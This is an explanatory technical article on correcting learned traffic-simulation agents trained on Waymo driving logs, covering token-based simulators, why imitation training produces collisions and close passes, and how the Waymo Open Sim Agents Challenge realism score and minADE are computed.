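# Preference alignment of traffic simulation agents trained on recorded driving

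## Simulated road users and how they are trained

Traffic simulation agents are computer-controlled cars, cyclists and pedestrians that share a virtual road with the self-driving software being tested. Most recent ones learn to move by imitating recorded human driving. Imitation leaves faults, such as passing a pedestrian too closely or running into a parked car. Preference alignment is further training meant to correct these faults by making the model more likely to produce behaviour that people prefer. Chatbot developers often learn these preferences by asking people to rank a model's outputs. Ranking traffic scenes is slow because a scene can hold more than a hundred moving agents, so some researchers compute the preferences from the recordings instead. The main example is DPA-OMF (Direct Preference Alignment from Occupancy Measure Matching Feedback), which Tian and Goel (2025) proposed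 in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*.

### Why the other road users have to react

Simulation is cheap and fast, and it spares a company from testing a risky software release on public streets. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the self-driving company Waymo, lists safety validation among the most promising uses of simulation. In safety validation, a developer runs the driving software through many randomly varied trials in realistic simulated traffic and estimates how often something goes wrong. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

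The easiest way to add road users to a simulation is to replay a log. A log, also called an expert demonstration, is a recording of real road users' movements in one scene, for example nine seconds in which a car turns left while a cyclist approaches. Replay works as long as the tested car behaves as it did in the log. Suppose that in the log the self-driving car cleared the junction before the cyclist arrived, but a new release of its software brakes halfway through the turn. The replayed cyclist rides straight into the car, and the developer counts a collision that a real cyclist would probably have avoided. Montali and colleagues call this gap between logged and simulated behaviour "pose divergence", and they point out that replayed agents look far more aggressive than real people because they cannot leave their recorded path.

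Unlike replay, hand-written rules let simulated drivers react to other traffic. The best-known set, the Intelligent Driver Model, computes a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car ahead. Montali and colleagues find agents of this kind overly accommodating, so driving software that forces its way into small gaps could pass a test it ought to fail. Even so, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, report that the popular simulators SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically use either simple rules or replay for the surrounding traffic. They add that such rules capture important aggregate patterns of traffic but struggle to reproduce how much individual drivers differ. *Waymax* (2023), which introduces a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, identifies the behaviour of other road users as a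 significant bottleneck for the field. Learned agents are meant to react to other traffic, as replayed ones cannot, without giving way as readily as rule-based ones.

### The recordings and the standard task

Most of the work on learned agents discussed here uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of driving logs introduced by Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. They searched a far larger store of driving data for moments when road users affected one another, such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, a pedestrian close to a car, or hard acceleration. They kept over 100,000 segments of 20 seconds each, about 574 hours, from six American cities. Labelling that much data by hand would have cost too much, so they used software that drew on the whole of each recording to convert the sensor data into a box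 for every road user, with a position, heading, size and velocity ten times a second. About 57% of the scenes contain at least one pedestrian, 16% at least one cyclist, and 46% more than 32 agents.

A model trained on these logs therefore learns from busy moments rather than typical driving, but the logs contain very few crashes. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has few examples of rare, dangerous situations.

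Waymo cuts the segments into 9.1-second scenes. At ten steps a second (10 Hz), each scene has 91 steps, which Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page divides into ten steps of history, the current step and 80 steps of future. There are 486,995 scenes for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. Each original segment yields five or six overlapping scenes on average, so the training set contains fewer independent situations than its size suggests.

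The standard task comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a public competition that Waymo has run since 2023. The model receives the map, the traffic signals and about one second of movement. It has to generate the next eight seconds for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian present at the end of that second, up to 128 in total, including the self-driving car. No new road users enter the scene. Entrants submit 32 futures per scene, and a realism score measures how well these fit the recording. The 32 futures reflect a limit of the data described on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. People might have done several different things after the same first second, but the recording contains only one of them.

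The competition requires entrants to keep the model that controls the traffic separate from the model that drives the self-driving car, so that a developer could later test a new release of the driving software with the same traffic model.

### One step of a token-based simulator

These traffic models borrow their design from language models. They choose each agent's next short movement, called a motion token, from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word fragment. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) developed this design at Waymo in *MotionLM* to forecast the paths of interacting road users. Tian and Goel use a small version of it, with one million adjustable parameters, as the model that DPA-OMF corrects.

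The network's scene encoder first condenses the road layout, the state of the traffic lights and the recent tracks of nearby road users into a set of numbers for each agent, computed relative to that agent's position and heading. The decoder then combines these numbers with the tokens that all the agents have used so far. For each agent, it assigns a probability to every token in the list.

The list has 169 entries, which Tian and Goel call acceleration tokens because each one specifies a change in the agent's velocity. Seff and colleagues divide the distance an agent can cover in half a second, from 18 metres backwards to 18 metres forwards along each of two axes, into 128 bins of about 28 centimetres. A token gives the number of bins to add to or subtract from the agent's previous displacement along each axis. Velocities change smoothly, so 13 options per axis are enough, which gives 13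 × 13 = 169 tokens. If a car has just covered 5 metres in half a second, a speed of 10 metres per second, the zero token moves it another 5 metres. The token for one extra bin forwards moves it about 5.3 metres, which raises its speed to roughly 10.6 metres per second.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For the car above, approaching a crossing, the policy might give 60% to holding its speed, 25% to gentle braking and 15% to all other tokens combined. The simulator then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Seff and colleagues draw only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the total, which removes very unlikely movements and keeps some variety.

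All the agents draw their tokens at the same time, without access to one another's choices. Seff and colleagues argue that this fits real traffic over such short intervals, despite the apparent risk of collisions, because a driver generally needs at least half a second to come off the accelerator when the vehicle ahead brakes. The simulator then moves every agent according to its token, and the decoder computes new probabilities from the updated scene. If the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb in the meantime, the probability of braking should now be higher. Sixteen rounds simulate eight seconds of traffic. The competition requires positions ten times a second, but Waymo lets entrants run their model as rarely as once a second and interpolate between the results.

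A rollout is a simulated continuation of a scene, produced by letting the model move every agent step by step. Two rollouts of the same scene can differ because of the random draws. For example, the car may stop for the pedestrian in one rollout and go first while the pedestrian waits in another.

Seff and colleagues measured how much it helps to let agents react to each other during a rollout. In scenes with two interacting road users, they compared the full model with a version that rolls out each agent without regard to the other's simulated movements. The predicted boxes collided in about 4.0% of scenes with the isolated version and 2.9% with the full model, a reduction of more than a quarter.

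*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same principle with different tokens. It cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces, groups similar pieces together, and uses a representative of each group as a token. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each have their own list of 512 to 2,048 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The road is also divided into tokens, each covering at most five metres. At every step the network relates an agent to its own past, then to the nearby map, then to other agents within 50 metres, and draws the agent's next token from the five most probable. Wu and colleagues chose five as a compromise, because always taking the most probable token gives little variety, while drawing more freely can lead to unrealistic motion or drift over many steps. Their models range from one million to 101 million parameters, and later correction methods often start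 from the seven-million version.

### What the training rewards

Training begins by translating each log into tokens. For MotionLM, a program works through an agent's recorded path and picks, at each step, the token that lands closest to the next recorded position. The network then learns by next-token prediction, which means giving high probability to the action that the log shows next. For a single scene, the quantity to minimise is

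$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\left(a_t^{i}\mid \mathbf{a}_{<t},\, c\right)
$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta$ the policy they define. $N$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the number of steps, which is 16 for eight seconds of driving in half-second steps. The logged token for agent $i$ at step $t$ is $a_t^{i}$, the logged tokens of all agents before that step are $\mathbf{a}_{<t}$, and the scene context from the encoder is $c$. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) gives essentially the same loss for SMART.

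The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the model gave the logged token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.01 it adds 4.6, and a model that gave all 169 tokens equal probability would add 5.1 every time. The formula has no term for collisions, kerbs or comfort, so the model learns about them only as far as they help it predict the next token.

The formula always uses the logged past. Even if the model would have braked at step three, at step four it receives the history in which the real driver kept going. Seff and colleagues use this arrangement, known as teacher forcing, because it tends to make training stable and needs no sampling. It also lets the computer process all the time steps in parallel. Training this way is open loop, meaning that the model predicts from logged states. Forecasting a car's whole eight-second path from the first recorded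 second is also open loop, and the forecast doesn't change even if a simulated pedestrian then walks into the road. Every rollout is closed loop, meaning that the model acts from the states that its own earlier actions produced. If a car has drifted half a metre towards the kerb, the model has to choose the car's next movement from there.

The reference model is the model at the end of imitation training. For example, Tian and Goel's reference model is their MotionLM network after 1.2 million training steps on the Waymo logs. Post-training is any further training meant to change the model's behaviour, such as the 200,000 steps they add to make some rollouts more probable and others less so.

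Post-training can also damage what the model has already learned, so researchers keep track of how far it has moved. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens is

$$
\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k} p(k)\,\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}
$$

where $k$ runs through the tokens. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If the reference model gives 70% to holding speed and 30% to braking, and the corrected model gives 50% to each, the divergence of the corrected model from the reference is 0.087. Measured in the opposite direction it is 0.082, so the order of the two distributions makes a difference. Imitation training itself fits this description: as Tian and Goel note, the best solution to next-token prediction is the policy with the smallest divergence from the human drivers' policy to the model's.

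### What "preferred" means

Tian and Goel showed five people pairs of simulated scenes and asked them to rank each pair by how realistic the traffic looked compared with their own driving experience. Preferred behaviour here means behaviour that a person would accept as real human driving, whereas in everyday speech the preferred driver is probably the considerate one. A driver who closes the gap on a merging car can seem more realistic than one who always lets others in.

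The term "human preference" is not used uniformly. Several teams in the 2023 competition filtered out futures that contained collisions, and Montali and colleagues remark that this goal agrees with human preference, apparently meaning that people don't want crashes. They still have doubts about the goal, because they define realistic agents as those that match the full range of real driving, including distracted drivers and close calls. Badly designed driving software would sometimes collide with real traffic, so it should sometimes collide with simulated traffic too. Agents that always get out of the way would hide the defect.

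## Why imitating logs produces behaviour people dislike

Agents trained on logs collide several times as often as the road users in those logs, so their faults can't all be copies of careless human driving. Researchers offer four explanations, some better supported than others: the training loss doesn't depend on a mistake's consequences, small mistakes build up over a rollout, the model learns misleading cues, and it assigns probability to movements that people wouldn't make.

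### Documented failures

Tian and Goel's project page for DPA-OMF shows several rollouts from their reference model. In one, a moving vehicle runs into stationary vehicles. In another, a cyclist fails to yield to a vehicle, and in another, a car stops too late and very close to the one in front. Their paper also includes a simulated pedestrian who collides with an oncoming vehicle.

In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) document similar faults in a small SMART model. At one intersection, the model produces off-road driving and a collision with crossing traffic. In other scenes, a vehicle entering a traffic circle fails to yield to a pedestrian and hits them, a parked car pulls out in front of a passing car that can't slow down in time, and a cyclist rides off the road. Both teams chose these scenes to show what their corrections fix, so the examples give little indication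 of how often such faults occur.

In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared the rates for all moving agents with those in the logs. They tested SMART after imitation training and after further closed-loop training with CAT-K, a method Zhang, Karkus and colleagues introduced in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024).

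| | Log replay | SMART | CAT-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that collide | 0.56% | 3.13% | 3.41% |
| Scenes with a collision | 5.20% | 15.10% | 15.70% |
| Agents that leave the road | 1.59% | 2.52% | 2.54% |
| Scenes in which an agent leaves the road | 14.40% | 19.10% | 19.50% |
| Scenes with a traffic-rule violation | 20.70% | 38.80% | 36.50% |

Real crashes are very rare in the data, so many of the "collisions" in the logs are probably overlaps between imprecisely measured bounding boxes. Even with these overlaps counted as collisions, SMART's agents collide between five and six times as often as the recorded road users. They also leave the road about 1.6 times as often.

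Ahmadi and colleagues report higher rates for their SMART model, 5.67% for collisions and 15.14% for leaving the road. They count only the road users that the Waymo competition scores: the self-driving car and up to eight others per scene. Wang and colleagues also get higher figures for SMART under the competition's rules, 5.50% and 12.50%, so the choice of which road users to count probably explains most of the difference.

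Neither set of figures separates collisions with pedestrians from other collisions, and neither counts close passes. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports pedestrian collisions. CARLA's default pedestrian collided with a vehicle in 23.3% of 2,000 runs, and the paper's own model did so in 7.5% of 10,000. However, these tests cover road crossings in CARLA, so they don't measure how often a traffic model trained on Waymo's logs hits pedestrians. The pedestrian failures above are therefore given as examples, without an estimate of how often they occur in such models.

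Agents can drive through most of the recorded scenes without crashing. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), agents learned by practising alongside copies of themselves instead of imitating people. On 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes, they reached their goals 99.81% of the time, with a collision rate of 0.44%. That study measures collisions differently from Wang and colleagues, and avoiding collisions doesn't make an agent drive like a person.

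### The loss takes no account of consequences

At each step, the imitation loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the logged token. Suppose a car passes one metre from a pedestrian, the log shows it going straight on, and the model gives the logged token a probability of 90%. This adds 0.105 to the loss, whether the remaining 10% is on gentle braking or on a small move towards the pedestrian. If the model gave the logged token 90% on an empty road, that would also add 0.105.

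A MotionLM token that adds one bin sideways makes the car drift by about 28 centimetres every half-second until another token corrects it. After two seconds the car has moved 1.1 metres and reached the pedestrian. On an empty road, the same drift would leave it slightly off-centre in its lane. Cao, Biyik and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning Based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* that when an accident is close, even a minor change of action can lead to a drastically different outcome.

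If the model can't get every situation right, the loss also favours the common ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model could either raise the logged token's probability from 0.80 to 0.82 in a thousand ordinary steps, or raise it from 0.50 to 0.99 in a single step beside a pedestrian. Improving the ordinary steps would lower the total loss by 24.7, compared with 0.7 for the pedestrian step.

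A direct way to test this explanation is to add a penalty for dangerous outcomes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did so for a planner, which is the software that drives a single car. They trained it on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and replayed all the other road users from the logs. Their method combines imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The planner's policy $\pi$ has to maximise

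$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]
$$

The left-hand term sums the rewards $r_t$ for the planner's own driving at each step $t$, with $\gamma$ giving less weight to later ones. The right-hand term, weighted by $\lambda$, is ordinary imitation of the logged data $\mathcal{D}$, in which a driver in situation $s$ took action $a$. The reward is zero while the car is safe. It turns negative when the car comes within one metre of another vehicle, so a gap of 0.4 metres gives a reward of −0.6. A similar penalty begins one metre inside the road edge and stops growing one metre beyond it. Lu and colleagues leave natural driving to the imitation term, so the reward doesn't include comfort or courtesy.

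To find hard scenes, they trained a classifier to predict whether an existing planner would crash or nearly crash in a given segment. On the hardest scenes, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. Ahmadi and colleagues describe this result as a cut in collisions, but a failure here is any segment in which the car collides or leaves the road at least once. Reinforcement learning without imitation was also less safe than the combination, and it produced swerves and abrupt acceleration.

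Unlike plain imitation, the combined method uses a safety reward and trains in closed loop. Lu and colleagues also tested a method that trains in closed loop but only imitates. Like plain imitation, it got substantially worse as the scenes got harder, and the method with the reward did better throughout. The algorithms differ in other respects, but this is fair evidence that the safety reward helped beyond the effect of closed-loop training.

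There is some evidence of the same kind for simulated traffic. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained their SMART model further with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, its collision rate fell from 5.67% to 4.51%, but its minADE, the average distance in metres between the log and the closest of its rollouts, rose slightly from 1.30 to 1.36. Tian and Goel suspect that their reference model already moves reasonably well but "lacks awareness of collisions". They suspect this because ranking its rollouts by collisions alone raised the realism score, though only from 0.721 to 0.724.

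### Small errors build up over a rollout

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. Open-loop training covers only positions that real drivers reached, and a rollout soon departs from them. Zhang and colleagues describe how small errors then compound. A slightly wrong movement puts the agent in a situation slightly unlike the logs, where its next prediction is less reliable and can take it further from them.

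An invented example shows how quickly small risks add up. Suppose that at every half-second step a car has a 2% chance of drawing a token that drifts towards a pedestrian. Eight seconds take 16 steps, so the chance of at least one such token is

$$
1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 0.28
$$

The model picks a good token 98% of the time, yet more than a quarter of its rollouts contain a drift. Many of these drifts would be harmless because a later token steers the car back.

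This calculation assumes that the chance of a drift stays at 2% whatever has already happened, so it shows only the effect of repetition. Under covariate shift, one mistake also raises the chance of the next. At a constant 2%, about 4% of rollouts would contain two or more drifts. If the chance rose to 10% after the first drift, because the car was now in an unfamiliar position, about 14% of rollouts would.

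Developers have little data for teaching the model how people recover from such positions, because the logs contain few examples and nobody can ask the recorded drivers what they would have done. Some developers instead add small random disturbances to the recorded paths. Zhang and colleagues report that this did not significantly improve SMART or an earlier token-based model, Trajeglish, on the Waymo task. They think random disturbances produce many positions the model would never reach and too few of those it does reach.

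Closed-loop training is a better test of whether covariate shift causes faults. If it does, training the model on positions it reaches itself should remove some of them. CAT-K trains this way but keeps the rollouts close enough to the log that the log is still a useful guide. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a planner for a single car, collisions fell by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9%.

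The results for whole traffic scenes are less clear. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CAT-K had a lower collision rate than SMART among the agents that the competition scores (4.7% against 5.5%), but a slightly higher rate among all moving agents, as the table above shows. Abnormal behaviour also became more frequent as CAT-K's rollouts went on. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, even though CAT-K was trained specifically to resist them. Covariate shift is therefore a well-supported cause of failure in planners, but it seems to account for only part of the problem in simulated traffic.

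### Misleading cues

A model can also predict an action correctly by relying on a cue that accompanies the action in the data but doesn't cause it, which is called causal confusion. For example, a car waiting at a red light is stationary at almost every recorded step. A model could predict this from the light or from the car having been stationary half a second earlier. Both cues work until the light turns green, when a model that relies on the car's past movement would keep it stationary. Next-token prediction encourages this shortcut because the history given to the model during training always comes from a real driver, who has already reacted to the light.

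Sometimes the log doesn't include the cause of a driver's action. Waymo's recordings come from sensors on a moving car, which can't detect objects hidden behind a lorry or beyond a certain distance. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle further down the road. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the log shows a car stopping for no visible reason, and the model may learn to stop in similar surroundings even when the road is clear. They show a CAT-K rollout that fits this explanation, in which a car stops abnormally and holds up the traffic behind it.

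But an abnormal stop could also come from accumulated error or from sampling a braking token by chance. Wang and colleagues cut the share of scenes with a collision by 31.2% by adding a second model that steers the simulator away from bad actions as it runs. They trained this model on automatic labels for unsafe, illegal or physically implausible movements. These labels would penalise a collision whatever its cause, so the improvement doesn't show that missing obstacles were the cause. Their results also suggest that covariate shift is part of the cause, since the second model worked much better when trained on the simulator's own rollouts than on logged data.

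A more direct test would compare how the same model behaves in scenes where the recording includes the cause of a driver's action and in scenes where that cause has been deliberately removed. Causal confusion is a plausible source of unexplained stops, but how much it contributes to collisions remains unknown without such a comparison.

### Probability on movements nobody made

Tian and Goel give a more mathematical reason for the faults. They argue that next-token prediction leads to mass covering, which means spreading probability widely enough to include everything people do, even if some of it lands on things people don't do. The argument rests on the direction of the KL divergence. If $p$ is the distribution of human actions in a situation and $\pi$ is the model's, the average loss is

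$$
-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[\log\pi(a)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)
$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the human choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can only reduce $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, the forward KL divergence.

Suppose that in some situation 70% of drivers hold their speed, 30% brake and nobody swerves. A model that gives 63% to holding speed, 27% to braking and 10% to swerving has a forward KL divergence of 0.105. For a model that always holds its speed, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives no probability to braking, which some drivers choose. The forward KL penalty therefore has no upper limit when a model leaves out a human behaviour, but it is modest when a model adds some behaviour that no driver shows. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, is infinite for the model that sometimes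 swerves and 0.36 for the one that always holds its speed.

However, this comparison leaves out the best model, which gives 70% to holding speed, 30% to braking and nothing to swerving. Its forward divergence is zero, the lowest possible value. A flexible enough model, with unlimited data and successful training, would therefore match the human distribution exactly and never swerve. It would collide only as often as people do, and copy any bad driving in the logs. The mass-covering argument, which uses forward KL to explain which way a model errs, therefore applies only when something prevents an exact match.

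One such limit comes from the simulators' design, in which agents draw their tokens independently at each step. Suppose a gap fits only one car, and in half the logs driver A goes while B waits, and in the other half B goes while A waits. If the choice were made in a single step, the closest such model in forward KL would give each driver a 50% chance of going. Both would then enter the gap in a quarter of rollouts, although this happens in none of the logs. The example exaggerates the problem, because real drivers usually settle who goes first over several half-second steps, and the simulated drivers can react after each one.

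Capacity may well limit the smallest models, but a model's design and training matter at least as much. Even after DPA-OMF, Tian and Goel's one-million-parameter model scores 0.739 for realism, against 0.761 for a SMART model with 102 million parameters. They attribute the gap mainly to their model's limited capacity and its design. But BehaviorGPT reaches 0.747 in the same comparison with only three million parameters. Zhang and colleagues also used CAT-K to make a seven-million-parameter SMART outperform the 102-million version.

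The evidence is stronger for a shortage of data in situations where mistakes are dangerous. Lu and colleagues trained a plain imitation planner on different selections of logs. It did much worse with the hardest 1%, about 40,000 segments, than with the full set of 6.4 million. They conclude that imitation needs a lot of data to capture what drivers prefer. The planner did best with the hardest 10%, about 400,000 segments, so the mix of situations matters as well as their number. With the safety reward added, the planner remained robust even when trained on the smallest selection.

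Collision rates are the clearest sign that current models don't match human driving exactly. If SMART had recovered human behaviour, its agents would collide about as often as the road users in the logs, but they collide over five times as often. This gap doesn't prove that mass covering is responsible, because Wang and colleagues measured it while sampling only from the most probable tokens, which removes much of the thinly spread probability. The harmful tokens must therefore include some to which the model assigned fairly high probability, at least once the rollout had reached an unfamiliar state.

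More data and larger models should reduce the faults caused by wrong probabilities, including the errors that build up in closed loop. They wouldn't eliminate the unexplained stops if every new log had the same blind spots. A perfect imitator would learn how often people stop given what the sensors recorded, and would reproduce those stops in simulated scenes where there is nothing to stop for.

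## How the realism of simulated traffic is scored

Collision rates alone can't show whether simulated traffic is realistic. Montali and colleagues point out that agents would have a collision rate of zero if they never moved. Waymo's competition, WOSAC, therefore compares simulated behaviour with recorded driving and combines the results into a realism score, or "realism meta-metric". Researchers use this score to judge most methods for correcting traffic models, and some also train on it directly.

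### From 32 rollouts to one number

A realistic simulator should give high probability to what the recorded road users did. The competition can't compute this probability directly because a scene consists of thousands of positions and headings, and entrants submit only their 32 rollouts, without their probabilities. Montali and colleagues therefore describe each scene by a few simple features, such as speed, and estimate probabilities by counting how often each value occurs in the rollouts.

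The evaluation program computes a car's speed, for example, at each of the 80 steps in all 32 rollouts, which gives 2,560 values. As *SceneDiffuser* (2024) explains, the program pools these values across steps and rollouts. It then sorts them into bins, each covering a range of speeds. Ahmadi and colleagues report 20 bins. If 512 of the 2,560 values lie between 9 and 10 metres per second, that bin has a probability of about 20%. The program also adds 0.1 to the count in every bin so that no bin has a probability of zero.

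Next, the program looks up the bin that contains the car's logged speed at each step. If the real car was travelling at 9.4 metres per second, that step receives the 20%. The program combines the steps with a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and converts the result back. A single tiny probability lowers a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. The formula that Ahmadi and colleagues give for the realism score of one scene is equivalent to

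$$
R = \sum_{f} w_f \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,t}\log p_{f,i}(b_{f,i,t})\right)
$$

Here $w_f$ is the weight of feature $f$. The inner sum covers the $M$ combinations of scored agent $i$ and time step $t$ that have usable data. The bin containing the logged value is $b_{f,i,t}$, and $p_{f,i}$ gives the share of agent $i$'s simulated values in that bin. The final score is the average of $R$ over all scenes, and higher is better. *ECoSim* (2026) describes averaging first over each agent's steps and then over agents, which would give more weight to agents that the sensors detected only briefly.

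For collisions and road departures, the program records only whether the event happened at any point in a rollout. If a car does not collide in the log but collides in one of the 32 rollouts, its collision value is about 31/32, or 0.97.

The table shows the features and weights of the 2025 edition as Pei and colleagues list them. The last column gives the results of SMART-R1, their further-trained version of SMART, on the competition's test scenes.

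| Feature | What the program measures | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear speed | Distance moved per step | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| Linear acceleration | Change in speed between steps | 0.05 | 0.408 |
| Angular speed | Change in heading per step | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| Angular acceleration | Change in angular speed between steps | 0.05 | 0.661 |
| Collision | Whether the agent hits another | 0.25 | 0.971 |
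| Distance to nearest object | Gap to the closest other agent, negative if they overlap | 0.10 | 0.392 |
| Time to collision | Seconds until a vehicle would hit another agent at constant speed | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Road departure | Whether the agent leaves the drivable area | 0.25 | 0.955 |
| Distance to road edge | Gap to the boundary of the drivable area | 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Red-light violation | Whether a vehicle passes a red light | 0.05 | 0.982 |

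SMART-R1's realism score of 0.7858 is the weighted sum of its results on each feature. Collisions and road departures contribute 0.48 of this, more than 60%, while the four features that describe how agents move contribute only 0.10. Simulated agents could therefore move quite unlike the recorded road users and still get a respectable score, as long as they rarely collide or leave the road. Montali and colleagues set the weights by hand and gave extra weight to collisions and road departures to promote safety.

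### A car that passes a pedestrian too closely

Suppose a car passes two metres from a pedestrian in the log but half a metre away in the simulator. They don't touch, so the collision value stays the same, and so do the values for speed and acceleration if the car otherwise drives as before. The close pass can affect only the distance to the nearest object and, if the car moved towards the kerb, the distance to the road edge.

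Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the car is beside the pedestrian for ten of the 80 steps. For the other 70, its nearest neighbour is ten metres away, both in the log and in every rollout. The bins are one metre wide. If all 32 rollouts pass at two metres, as the log does, the car's value for distance to the nearest object is

$$
\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{10/80}\times\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{70/80}\approx 0.69
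$$

If all 32 rollouts pass at half a metre instead, the bin for two metres contains only the 0.1 that the program adds to every bin, so its probability is about 0.00004. The car's value drops to 0.25. With a weight of 0.10, this lowers the realism score by 0.044 if the car is the only scored agent.

An occasional close pass lowers the score far less. If the car passes at half a metre in one of the 32 rollouts, its value falls from 0.686 to 0.683, which lowers the realism score by 0.0003. If the car hit the pedestrian in that rollout instead, the collision term alone would lower the realism score by 0.0078, nearly 30 times as much. Both losses would be smaller in a typical scene, where the score depends on several agents.

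The score also depends on the width of the bins. If one bin covered zero to three metres, the score for this feature would be the same however many rollouts contained the close pass. The feature also doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car. If the real car also passed 40 centimetres from a parked car on its other side, the parked car would be its nearest object in both cases. Only the pedestrian's own distance value would change, provided the pedestrian is among the scored agents.

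Time to collision probably wouldn't catch such a pass. Waymo's documentation for the 2025 edition describes it as "Filtered for vehicles only", the same words it uses for red-light violations. The filter therefore seems to apply to the agent being scored, which would leave out the pedestrian's value but keep the car's. However, the car's value depends on the object it is following. Montali and colleagues identify that object by its heading and sideways position, so a pedestrian who crosses the road or stands beside it wouldn't normally count, though one walking ahead in the same direction as the car might.

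### What logged driving itself scores

To find a practical ceiling for the score, Montali and colleagues submitted 32 copies of each recorded future in place of simulated ones. Under the rules in force from December 2023, the copies scored 0.722, compared with 0.645 for the best competitor in their results. The copies scored 1.000 for collisions and for road departures, but only 0.561 for speed and 0.330 for acceleration.

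A perfect copy scores below 1 because the program pools all the time steps into one histogram. A car that slows from 15 to 5 metres per second has speeds in several bins, so no bin can have a probability of 1. For the same reason, 32 perfect copies of the log scored 0.69 in the pedestrian example. Waymo's documentation seems to describe a separate histogram for each time step, but with separate histograms the copies would have scored close to 1 on every feature.

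The score from the formula above cannot exceed 1, because it averages probabilities using weights that add up to 1. Cornelisse argues otherwise in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, saying that the score has no natural upper bound and might even exceed 1. For a given log, the geometric mean is highest when the bin probabilities match the frequencies in the log. Copying the log is therefore the best possible entry, apart from small effects of the added 0.1.

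This also means that a simulator that reproduced human behaviour perfectly would score lower than the copies. It would have no information about whether the recorded driver had turned left or gone straight on, so some of its rollouts would show the other choice. The test with copied logs doesn't show how much lower it would score.

PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, an independent version of the scoring program, provides more recent estimates of the ceiling. On 10,000 validation scenes, copied logs score 0.833, a SMART model fine-tuned in closed loop scores 0.795, and random driving scores 0.497. The useful range of the score is therefore much narrower than zero to one, and the SMART model is nearly 90% of the way from random driving to the ceiling.

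### Distance from the log

Researchers usually report minADE, the distance between the log and the closest rollout, alongside the realism score. The name is short for minimum average displacement error, and for one agent the formula is

$$
\mathrm{minADE} = \min_{k=1,\dots,32}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert x_t^{(k)} - x_t^{*}\right\rVert
$$

Here $x_t^{(k)}$ is the agent's position at step $t$ of rollout $k$, $x_t^{*}$ is its logged position and $T$ is the number of steps. The competition uses minADE only to break ties, according to *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023).

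Taking the closest of 32 rollouts allows for some variety, since the other 31 can show different behaviour without affecting the score, but a good simulator can still score badly. Suppose that 2% of drivers make a U-turn at some junction and the recorded driver was one of them. A simulator that gives the U-turn the correct 2% probability would produce none in 32 rollouts about 52% of the time, and all of its rollouts would then be far from the log. Small differences in speed also add up. A car that travels one metre per second slower than the recorded one is eight metres behind after eight seconds, and its average error is about four metres, even if its driving would look normal to anyone watching.

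A poor simulator can also get a good minADE, because minADE is calculated from only the closest rollout. In the results of Montali and colleagues, Joint-MultiPath++ had a lower minADE than Wayformer, a forecasting model run with 32 identical rollouts (2.05 metres against 2.50). Yet Wayformer had the higher realism score (0.575 against 0.533), largely because Joint-MultiPath++ did much worse on collisions and road departures. Across all entries, methods with a lower minADE still tended to get higher realism scores.

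### What the score leaves out

Because each scene has only one recorded future, rollouts in which a car safely goes ahead of a pedestrian can lose points if the real driver waited, even if many drivers would have gone first. Averaging over tens of thousands of scenes reduces this problem, because models score better overall when they give common choices more probability than rare ones. Varied rollouts can also raise the score. Wayformer scored 0.421 when Montali and colleagues ran it with varied rollouts, up from 0.338 with 32 copies of its most likely one. The score can therefore be informative about a model's behaviour across many scenes, but a low score in one scene is weak evidence that anything went wrong there.

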